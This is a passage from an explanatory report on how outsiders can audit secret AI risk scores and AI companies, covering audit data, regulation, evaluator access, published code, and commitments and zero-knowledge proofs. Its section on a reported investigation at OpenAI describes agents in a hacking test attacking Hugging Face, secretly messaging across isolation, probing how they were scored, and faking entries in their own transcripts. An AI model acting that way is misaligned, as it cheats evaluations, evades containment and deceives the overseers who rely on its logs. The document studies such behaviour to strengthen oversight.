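Zaccour and colleagues used records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and survey data on 221,702 people in New York. They trained a model on 70% of each dataset, to predict reoffending in Georgia and public health coverage in New York. A simulated auditor used the remaining 30% to measure whether the model treated racial groups differently. The researchers repeated this over 100 random splits of the data, and also created versions with a very large racial gap. They then degraded the auditor's data in five ways.

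| What the auditor received | Effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|
| Totals with random noise added | Usually accurate, except with very heavy noise or small samples |
| A small sample | With a true gap of 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500 |
| Records without some of the model's inputs | Large gaps looked smaller, and removing the main inputs could hide them |
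| Records with 1% of important values missing for one group | 28% of estimates fell outside the range that complete data gave |
| Synthetic records, which imitate the real ones statistically | Gaps looked smaller than they were, and one method suggested equal treatment every time |

Totals have proved useful before. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a fraud detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But auditors can use totals to check only what somebody thought to count beforehand. An auditor who suspects that payments score too low can't check this in a table that doesn't list payments separately. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want companies to publish such totals in addition to giving auditors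 individual records.

Noise is also a bigger problem for rare harms than for the racial gaps in their study. The study used differential privacy, which adds random noise to a total to hide whether any one person is in the data. The noise added to each count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen setting. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 28. With more than 5,000 people in the data, the racial gaps were still visible. But in the sampling test for the low tier, the auditor has to tell 3 harmful actions from 15, and that much noise would hide the difference. At $\epsilon = 1$, the noise is about 1.4, which is less than the count's own chance variation.

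Missing inputs are a problem only if the auditor has to rerun the model. A provider could therefore offer a log containing only scores and outcomes for a calibration test, but it would have to keep the complete inputs for an auditor who wants to recalculate scores.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) argue in the plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* that people should take a disturbing finding seriously even if the data are imperfect, because incomplete data tend to hide disparities. This is right for synthetic data but less safe as a general rule, because in their simulations, values missing from only one group could make a fairly even-handed model look biased. The study covers yes-or-no predictions about people, so its numbers don't carry over directly to risk scores for agents.

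### Statements that a reader could prove false

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the "model card" in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short document that states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. One of their examples describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card says the model is meant for fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, and no measurement could disprove that. The card also reports that a larger share of the smiles it detected were false for older men than for other groups. Anyone with the model and the photographs could repeat that test to check the result.

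The same distinction applies to claims about a secret risk score. "Our score reliably identifies dangerous actions" is hard to contradict. An auditor could compare a more specific claim with the log, such as "In January, reviewers checked 3,000 random low-tier actions scored by version 4.2 and found 4 harmful," because it includes a month, a version and a count. The provider would also have to state what it counted as harmful, but it would not have to disclose anything about the formula.

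Absolute rules are even easier to test. If a document like AgentRiskBOM states that the agent never sends external email without approval, a single log entry showing an unapproved one can refute it. But a log with no such entry proves the rule only if the log is complete.

In practice, many documents fall short of this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how developers often see documentation as slow and optional, and how nobody clearly specifies or enforces what it should contain. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) now provides an international vocabulary for sorting the information that people may need about an AI system. It should make documents easier to compare, but developers can still write vague claims under standard headings.

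### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs and documentation for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The requirements would generally cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not one that tidies an engineer's files.

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

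Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, throughout the system's lifetime. The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to contain a score, a threshold or a later outcome.

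The technical standards may therefore matter more than the Act's own wording. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. If the final logging standards leave out thresholds, a company could comply with them and auditors still couldn't tell from its logs whether the right actions reached a person. Providers and companies using the systems must generally keep logs for at least six months, which is half the period the German rule sets for credit scores and short for harms that take time to surface.

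The documentation duties are more demanding. A provider must describe the system's general logic, main design choices, accuracy and limitations, and include dated and signed test reports. It must keep these documents for ten years. An authority can check a signed report against the underlying test data to see whether the report is wrong.

Providers give the technical documentation only to authorities that request it and, in some cases, to a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether a system complies. The public never sees the statements in the documentation that authorities are supposed to check. Most providers of systems for the listed uses assess their own compliance. Article 78 requires authorities and notified bodies to protect trade secrets, including source code. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found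 the other evidence insufficient.

The instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy that companies using it can expect and how the provider measured it, so those companies can test the figure on their own cases. But the Act leaves the choice of measure fairly open, and a provider could report how well a score ranks actions without giving a harm rate.

If the risk score comes from a separate supplier and forms part of a high-risk system, the supplier must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The article that requires this agreement also protects the supplier's trade secrets, so how much an auditor sees will depend a good deal on how well the provider negotiated.

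### Source attributes in US health software

The United States has come closest to a compulsory model card in health care. In December 2023 the federal office for health information technology finalised a rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025 the rule has required developers of certified medical-record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, the uses it is unsuitable for, its inputs, how the developer checked it for fairness and how well it performed in tests, but not its formula.

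Hospitals can test some of these statements on their own patients. The University of Michigan did so before the rule existed, testing the AUC that Epic had reported for its first sepsis model. Epic and the university would have had much less to dispute if Epic had only described the model as accurate.

The rule is weaker on evidence from outside the developer. If nobody has validated a tool on external data, the software may indicate that the information isn't available. A hospital can still use that notice to decide whether to run its own test first. Patients don't benefit directly, because the attributes are for the software's users.

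In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the source attribute requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, would remove or revise more than half of the office's certification criteria. Without those requirements, a hospital that wants a developer's test results would have to ask for them in its contract.

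## What have auditors of AI companies been allowed to see and publish?

A hospital can test a secret sepsis score on its own patients without the developer's cooperation, but outsiders can't test an AI company's unreleased models this way, because the models, the logs and the staff who read the logs are all inside the company. Outside auditors have so far gained access by agreement, largely on the companies' terms.

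### Matching access to the question

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who can only submit inputs and read outputs will miss failures, because they have to guess which inputs to try. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internals to calculate which inputs would make it misbehave. They can also retrain a copy to see whether safety training has merely hidden a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

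Auditors of a risk score may learn more from access to documents than from access to the model. If staff changed 200 scores while the approval queue was overflowing, the scoring model's weights would be unchanged, but the company's files might contain a message asking somebody to clear the queue.

Auditors also have reasons not to ask for every kind of access, since each one takes time, exposes another secret, and may not help answer their question. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, internal access hardly improved estimates of an average but helped a good deal in detecting swapped responses. An auditor testing calibration therefore needs much less access than one checking whether the scores are genuine. But matching access to purpose is difficult because auditors often find out halfway through which records they should have asked for.

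In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the confidence it is supposed to provide. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much the auditor had to take on trust. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more non-public information and examines the whole company, including models that only its staff use. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

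Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the best current practice and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. If that is right, no auditor can currently certify that a leading AI company is telling them the truth. Checking a risk score is a much narrower task. An auditor with unaltered inputs and the declared model can recalculate a few thousand scores in an afternoon, so auditors could have strong evidence that a company reports its scores honestly long before they have strong evidence that it is honest overall.

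Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such reviews and would benefit from more demand for them. But the proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient reviewer, and wait before moving between auditing and industry.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, send in a small team. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the work. The terms are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026):

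| | What the investigators had | What they didn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, in three visits | The weeks or months that METR thinks a full investigation could take |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI | Later events, in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | How the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked |
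| Models to query | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents involved | The internal research model that made up the other 95% |
| Records | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| People | Nine OpenAI researchers | |

OpenAI didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had already published as suitable for such an investigation. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, since perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

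Despite the limits, the investigators learned that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

METR at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could miss agents that talked on the message board without attacking anyone. Because METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which included every agent whose record matched a simple search for the message board's location. This search left much less room for judgement about what was relevant. Under the original two-day agreement, METR would have had to publish its findings from the narrower set.

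The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that the collection held only a bit over 90% of the activity because individual transcripts had gaps. An auditor of risk scores could run the same test by drawing 100 changes at random from the systems on which agents act and searching the score log for the matching entries.

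METR also found that agents had been practising how to falsify their own transcripts. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran a hidden one. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a subtle one would have been harder to find. A log of oversight decisions therefore needs protection from tampering by the agents as well as by the provider.

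The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. METR found no case of the model lying about what it read but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. An auditor with thousands of oversight decisions to check will also be tempted to use the model that made them.

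METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations. They write that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI let METR describe the scope and terms of the work and could redact any other non-public information. It allowed thirty of the more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the private report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers lose little from the paraphrasing, but they lose more from the redaction of information about how OpenAI trained and used the research model, because the training may have caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned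 fixes would address the cause.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had "employee-like access". Its six members had company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29 and included about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it.

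METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The public can examine part of the evidence. Anthropic's internal capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

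According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

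The same access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that outsiders could not have found. In the public report, released in August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than a doubling. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

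A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was true on that indicator. But it was much less informative than "roughly 2", the wording METR thought would have told readers more. When a number is close to a threshold, a company can describe it accurately and still make it sound further away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is another reason for an auditor to ask for numerical scores with margins of error, not just tier labels.

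### Why few redactions don't mean much

METR's other work for Anthropic had different terms. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

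| Review | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | What it cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (August) | Transcripts, messages and nine researchers | Redact non-public information | Some reasoning extracts and training details |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Review and edit | METR approved the edited text |
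| Misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact anything | Nothing |
| Research speed (November) | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but nothing was redacted from it. The November review, which was based on the deepest access, had most of its best evidence redacted. Jurkovic and colleagues had read one document, so they had few secrets to reveal, whereas the November team had seen a great many. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare how open companies are, because a company that shows its auditors nothing sensitive has nothing to redact.

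Company control hasn't stopped auditors from publishing disagreements, either. METR was able to report that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well. But Anthropic gains some credibility from allowing such reviews, and we can't tell from either case what a company would do with a finding that threatened a major product launch.

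### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the discussions.

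*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what reviewers published until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on from that position. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its work with reviewers. It said that reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reserved the right to check and approve reports from new firms that were still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. Its usual practice, it said, is to take out secret details and let reviewers disclose when the cuts were large.

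A company with the right to approve an auditor's report can hold back one that contains no secrets, or delay it until the findings are out of date. If the company may only remove secrets, it has to identify each one and can be asked why it matters. METR's terms at OpenAI were closer to this second arrangement, and an auditor of risk scores should insist on the same.

The companies mainly feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Fear of leaks is realistic, because evaluators are attractive targets and have small budgets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March that gave access to public models. In May, other attackers had probed its systems and tried to read internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as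 near-misses and spent more on security. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. METR (2026) explained in February that, at the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

One proposed remedy was to have company employees observe the evaluators. That could make staff more guarded in interviews, and the company would learn which records interested the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

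A ban of that kind, if it applied to organizations and not just to individuals, would have prevented METR's last visit to OpenAI, when it received the fuller set of transcripts. That visit was on August 15 and 16, and METR's work at Anthropic had begun on August 12. Such a ban would also make companies harder to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month, with access to each company's most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning. In banking, comparisons between lenders revealed biases that inspections of single banks had missed. A ban on individuals would protect most of the same secrets while restricting evaluators less, provided the evaluator keeps its teams separate.

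Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But the companies choose which evaluators to admit. The October dispute was about what those evaluators may disclose outside the companies.

### When the evidence is the secret

Some arguments over redaction are hard to settle because both sides are right. A person with experience of the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. In METR's study of research speed, for example, detailed evidence about how AI accelerates Anthropic's research would help the public judge how soon AI might outpace human control, but it would also help a rival speed up its own research. METR found that it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly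 without revealing what they concealed.

Risk scores would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an auditor finds that a provider's scoring model assigns a risk of 0.1% to any deletion an agent makes through the backup tool. Customers need to know this, but publishing it would reveal something about the formula, and an agent that read it could learn to make all its deletions through the backup tool. The auditor could instead publish that the model rated 12 of 200 dangerous test actions as low risk. Customers would then know how large the problem is, but not how to avoid it while they wait for the provider to fix the model.

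Cotra, who was one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators to be honest, but wouldn't need to rely on their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Companies could learn from each other's safety methods, which they rarely share privately, and scientists with no financial interest in faster progress could join the discussion. Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

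Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the auditor's conclusion because they think many details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. In their scheme, the public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would read the full version. Financial audits work in roughly the same way, in that few investors see the invoices behind a set of accounts.

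The disagreement depends largely on how settled the science is. Financial auditors share accounting standards. Cotra points out that no similar standards exist for judging whether people could lose control of AI, and that companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to verify. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, a bare verdict depends heavily on which expert the company invited.

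A calibration test of a risk score is closer to the accounting case. A short verdict such as "Reviewers found 15 harmful actions among 3,000, where the provider predicted 3" includes most of the evidence for it, since anyone can calculate how unlikely that result would be if the score were accurate. Judging whether a scoring model would recognise a new kind of disaster is closer to Cotra's case, because customers would want to see which test actions the auditor tried and why.

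### What X left out of its published code

The social media platform X released much of the code behind its recommendations in 2023 and updated it in 2025, so outsiders can read that code without negotiating access. X said in 2023 that the code would let them work out, with reasonable accuracy, what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far the code allows this.

The release contains about 615,000 lines, far too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline that a user sees and followed each decision backwards to the code and data that produced it. They first checked whether the live system could still reach a given piece of code, because the release also contains remnants of the 2023 version. Without that check, 36 references to settings in unused code would have looked like gaps. They then put each component into one of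 four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The formula that converts a reputation score to a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers in use | How far to mark down posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow |
| III | That the system asks another component for an answer | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
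| IV | Only a name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts |

In the class II example, the code multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75 unless X has set another value in the live system. Suppose such a post scores 0.80 and competes with a followed account's post at 0.70. Multiplying by 0.75 lowers its score to 0.60, so it ranks below the other post. If X has changed the factor to 0.90, it scores 0.72 and ranks above it. Reading all the code would therefore not tell an auditor which post the user sees first. Thresholds in graded oversight are usually settings of this kind, so an auditor needs the values in use as well as the code.

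Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, points where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X didn't release. X published much of the system but largely left out the parts that matter most to users. The components that decide which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest mostly fall into classes III and IV, and the move to Grok has made this worse. A provider of risk scores could similarly release the code that sorts actions into tiers but keep secret the language model that supplies the scores.

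When X's published code refers to something X left out, outsiders can't tell from the code whether the omission protects users, protects the business or hides something embarrassing. X may be right to withhold the exact rules of a spam filter, because spammers could use them to evade it. It is harder to see what harm would come from explaining how a post gets onto the evergreen list. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

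The inventory is still useful because it replaces a general complaint about secrecy with 13 specific requests. Regulators in the European Union can already require very large platforms to explain how their recommender systems work, and vetted researchers can apply for non-public data. Either group could go through the list and ask X to supply each missing part, show it to somebody in confidence or explain why it can do neither.

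### What state laws require

California has made that kind of explanation compulsory in one area. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the secret allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers of a redacted framework should therefore know that something is missing and the developer's reason for removing it, unlike readers of X's code. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so the justification may go unchecked. The developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law presumably allows it to report that none were.

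New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.

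Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This will give auditors more bargaining power, because companies covered by the law can't go without an audit, as they can now if they dislike METR's terms. Companies can still try to choose an undemanding auditor, so the audits' usefulness will depend largely on what auditors can insist on seeing and who decides what the public version leaves out.

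None of the three laws would help much with the running example. They cover the largest developers of advanced models, so they generally wouldn't apply to a smaller company that sells risk scores for other people's agents. California's definition of catastrophic risk also starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes 30 invoices somebody still needed is far below that threshold, even if it does so every day. A customer who wants an auditor to check the risk score will have to write the auditor's access and right to publish into the contract with the provider.

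## Can a secret score be checked without making it public?

A provider can let someone check its scoring model without publishing it. It can show the model to a person bound to secrecy, publish a digital fingerprint of it, attach a mathematical proof to each score, or run an auditor's tests on a machine from which the model can't be copied. The methods differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

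### Confidential review

Courts have the most practice at checking secrets without making them public. A US federal judge can issue a protective order that limits how a company's trade secret is revealed. The order names the people who may see the secret, and they usually agree in writing to follow the order first. For software, an expert typically reads the code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages. The expert then writes a report, and the court seals the passages that would reveal the secret.

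For the running example, an order might divide access like this:

| | Formula and weights | Action log | Expert's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | Yes | Yes | Writes it |
| Customer's outside lawyers | Only where the report depends on them | Yes | In full |
| Customer's managers | No | Yes | Without the secret passages |
| Public | No | No | The conclusion, if the court allows it |

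The order bars the managers from seeing the formula because a customer who had it would no longer need to buy the scores. A regulator doesn't have to negotiate access if a statute lets it demand documents and requires its staff to keep them secret, as with the European data protection authorities that now assess disputed credit explanations.

Reading the code can reveal things that the owner never declared. New York City's medical examiner developed a program to estimate how likely it was that a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample, and kept the code secret. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in one case, under a protective order that kept it from the public. The defence's expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, and that the user might not know. The laboratory stood by its results. Experts for other defendants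 whose cases had relied on the program couldn't check the code until 2017, when the judge lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request.

The provider and the customer both have to trust a third-party expert's competence, independence and computer security. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) say that using such third parties is rarely practical, because the work needs scarce expertise and the two sides often can't agree on anyone. That seems too pessimistic where the reviewer is appointed by law, as in bank supervision, but it fits a small company negotiating with a large provider.

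Even a trusted expert can't tell from reading a model whether it produced last month's scores. To make that possible to check, the provider must have committed to a specific model before producing the scores.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A provider can use a cryptographic commitment to bind itself to one version of a file without revealing it. The provider runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. If the provider later shows an auditor a different file, that file's fingerprint won't match the published one.

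In the running example, the provider would publish a fingerprint of version 4.2 of the scoring model, including its thresholds, before using it. The provider's software would add each new score to a log and publish the log's latest fingerprint every evening. An auditor who later receives the log in confidence could recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the published ones.

A toy version shows why an edit becomes visible. The starting value is 500, and each entry's fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the score in tenths of a percent, and keeping the last three digits.

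| Action | Score | Fingerprint | Edited score | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 0.1% | 501 | 0.1% | 501 |
| Delete a database | 20% | 707 | 0.1% | 508 |
| Send a report | 2% | **969** | 2% | **576** |

The provider published 969 that evening. If its staff later lower the database score to 0.1%, the log produces 576 instead of 969, and the auditor knows that somebody changed the log.

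The toy function is easy to cheat, because staff could also raise the last score to 41.3%, which brings the fingerprint back to 969. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about $10^{77}$ possible fingerprints, and nobody has found two files that share one. The software should also mix a secret random number into each entry. Otherwise somebody who knew the action could try all 1,001 scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and see which one gives the published fingerprint.

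An auditor can check one score without the whole log. The software can combine the fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. An auditor can then check any of a day's roughly 3,300 entries with 12 other fingerprints, which total less than 400 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) points to the public logs of website certificates as a precedent for this structure, and cites a design in which 3 KB of proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

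*Mandato* (2026) applies hash chains to AI agents' decisions and has an outside service timestamp a fingerprint of each batch. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a company that deletes old records must keep enough of the chain for the remaining records to stay verifiable.

The auditor has to trust the hash function and be sure that the provider published only one fingerprint a day, in a place it can't edit. Otherwise, the provider could keep two versions of the log and later produce whichever suited it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* says that a commitment shows that a record existed in a particular form at or before a certain time. If the provider produced a score at 9 in the morning and edited it at noon, the evening's fingerprint would cover the edited version. Sending each score's fingerprint to the customer immediately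 would close most of that gap. But separate commitments to the model and the log still don't show that the model produced the scores in the log.

### Proving that the hidden model produced the score

With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor can verify that the committed model gives a particular score for a particular input without learning anything else about the model.

The idea is easiest to see with a formula that only multiplies and adds. Suppose the provider has committed to two secret weights, 3 and 5. An action has the values 4 and 2, so its score is $3 \times 4 + 5 \times 2 = 22$. The provider proves this as follows:

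1. It picks two random masks, say 10 and 7, commits to them, and announces what they would give as weights: $10 \times 4 + 7 \times 2 = 54$.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 6.
3. The provider multiplies each weight by 6, adds the mask, and reveals the results, 28 and 37.
4. The auditor checks that $28 \times 4 + 37 \times 2$ equals $54 + 6 \times 22$. Both are 186.

The auditor has seen 28 and 37 but not 3 and 5, and can't calculate 3 and 5 without the masks. A provider that falsely claimed a score of 2 would have to announce 174 instead of 54, and would pass the check only if the auditor then picked 6. Real systems choose the auditor's number from a range so large that the provider has almost no chance of guessing it. They also use a kind of commitment that lets the auditor confirm that numbers like 28 and 37 combine the committed weights and masks. Many systems calculate the auditor's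 number from a fingerprint of the provider's earlier messages instead of having an auditor pick it, so the provider can write the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Proving that a neural network was run correctly is far slower than running it. The network has billions of weights, and the proof has to account for every intermediate result. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the provider proves that each pair of input and output appears in a table of correct pairs (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). The proof also needs exact arithmetic, in some systems with 256-bit numbers, whereas AI chips normally use 8- or 16-bit numbers.

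### What proofs cost in 2026

Two years ago, proofs were practical only for small models. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported audit costs starting at $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still called proofs computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters.

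Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere, presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a committed model wrote a given reply. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token.

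Other recent systems involve different compromises. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's result on a set of test cases. *Sable* (2026) proves the exact result of every rounding step but doesn't yet hide the weights, so it isn't suitable for a secret formula.

| System | Parameters | Proving time | Hardware and limits |
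|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | 22 seconds per reply | Server without a GPU |
| NanoZK (2026) | 124 million | 14 minutes | Projection from smaller tests |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | One A100; main operations only |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | About 16–25 seconds for 1,024 tokens | One newer GPU; weights not hidden |
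| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU, working in batches |

The systems prove somewhat different statements on different machines, so the table shows the order of magnitude better than it shows a ranking.

FlashProve's figures give a rough budget for the running example, assuming the risk scores come from a model of Maverick's size and each action takes 1,024 tokens to describe. At 110 tokens a second, one GPU could prove a random sample of 3,000 scores in about 8 hours, or all 100,000 in 11 days. At $3 an hour for the machine, the sample would cost about $23 and the full month about $780. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Each proof is 18.78 MB, so the sample would fill 56 GB. The commitment to the model takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, or 13 years of this agent's work.

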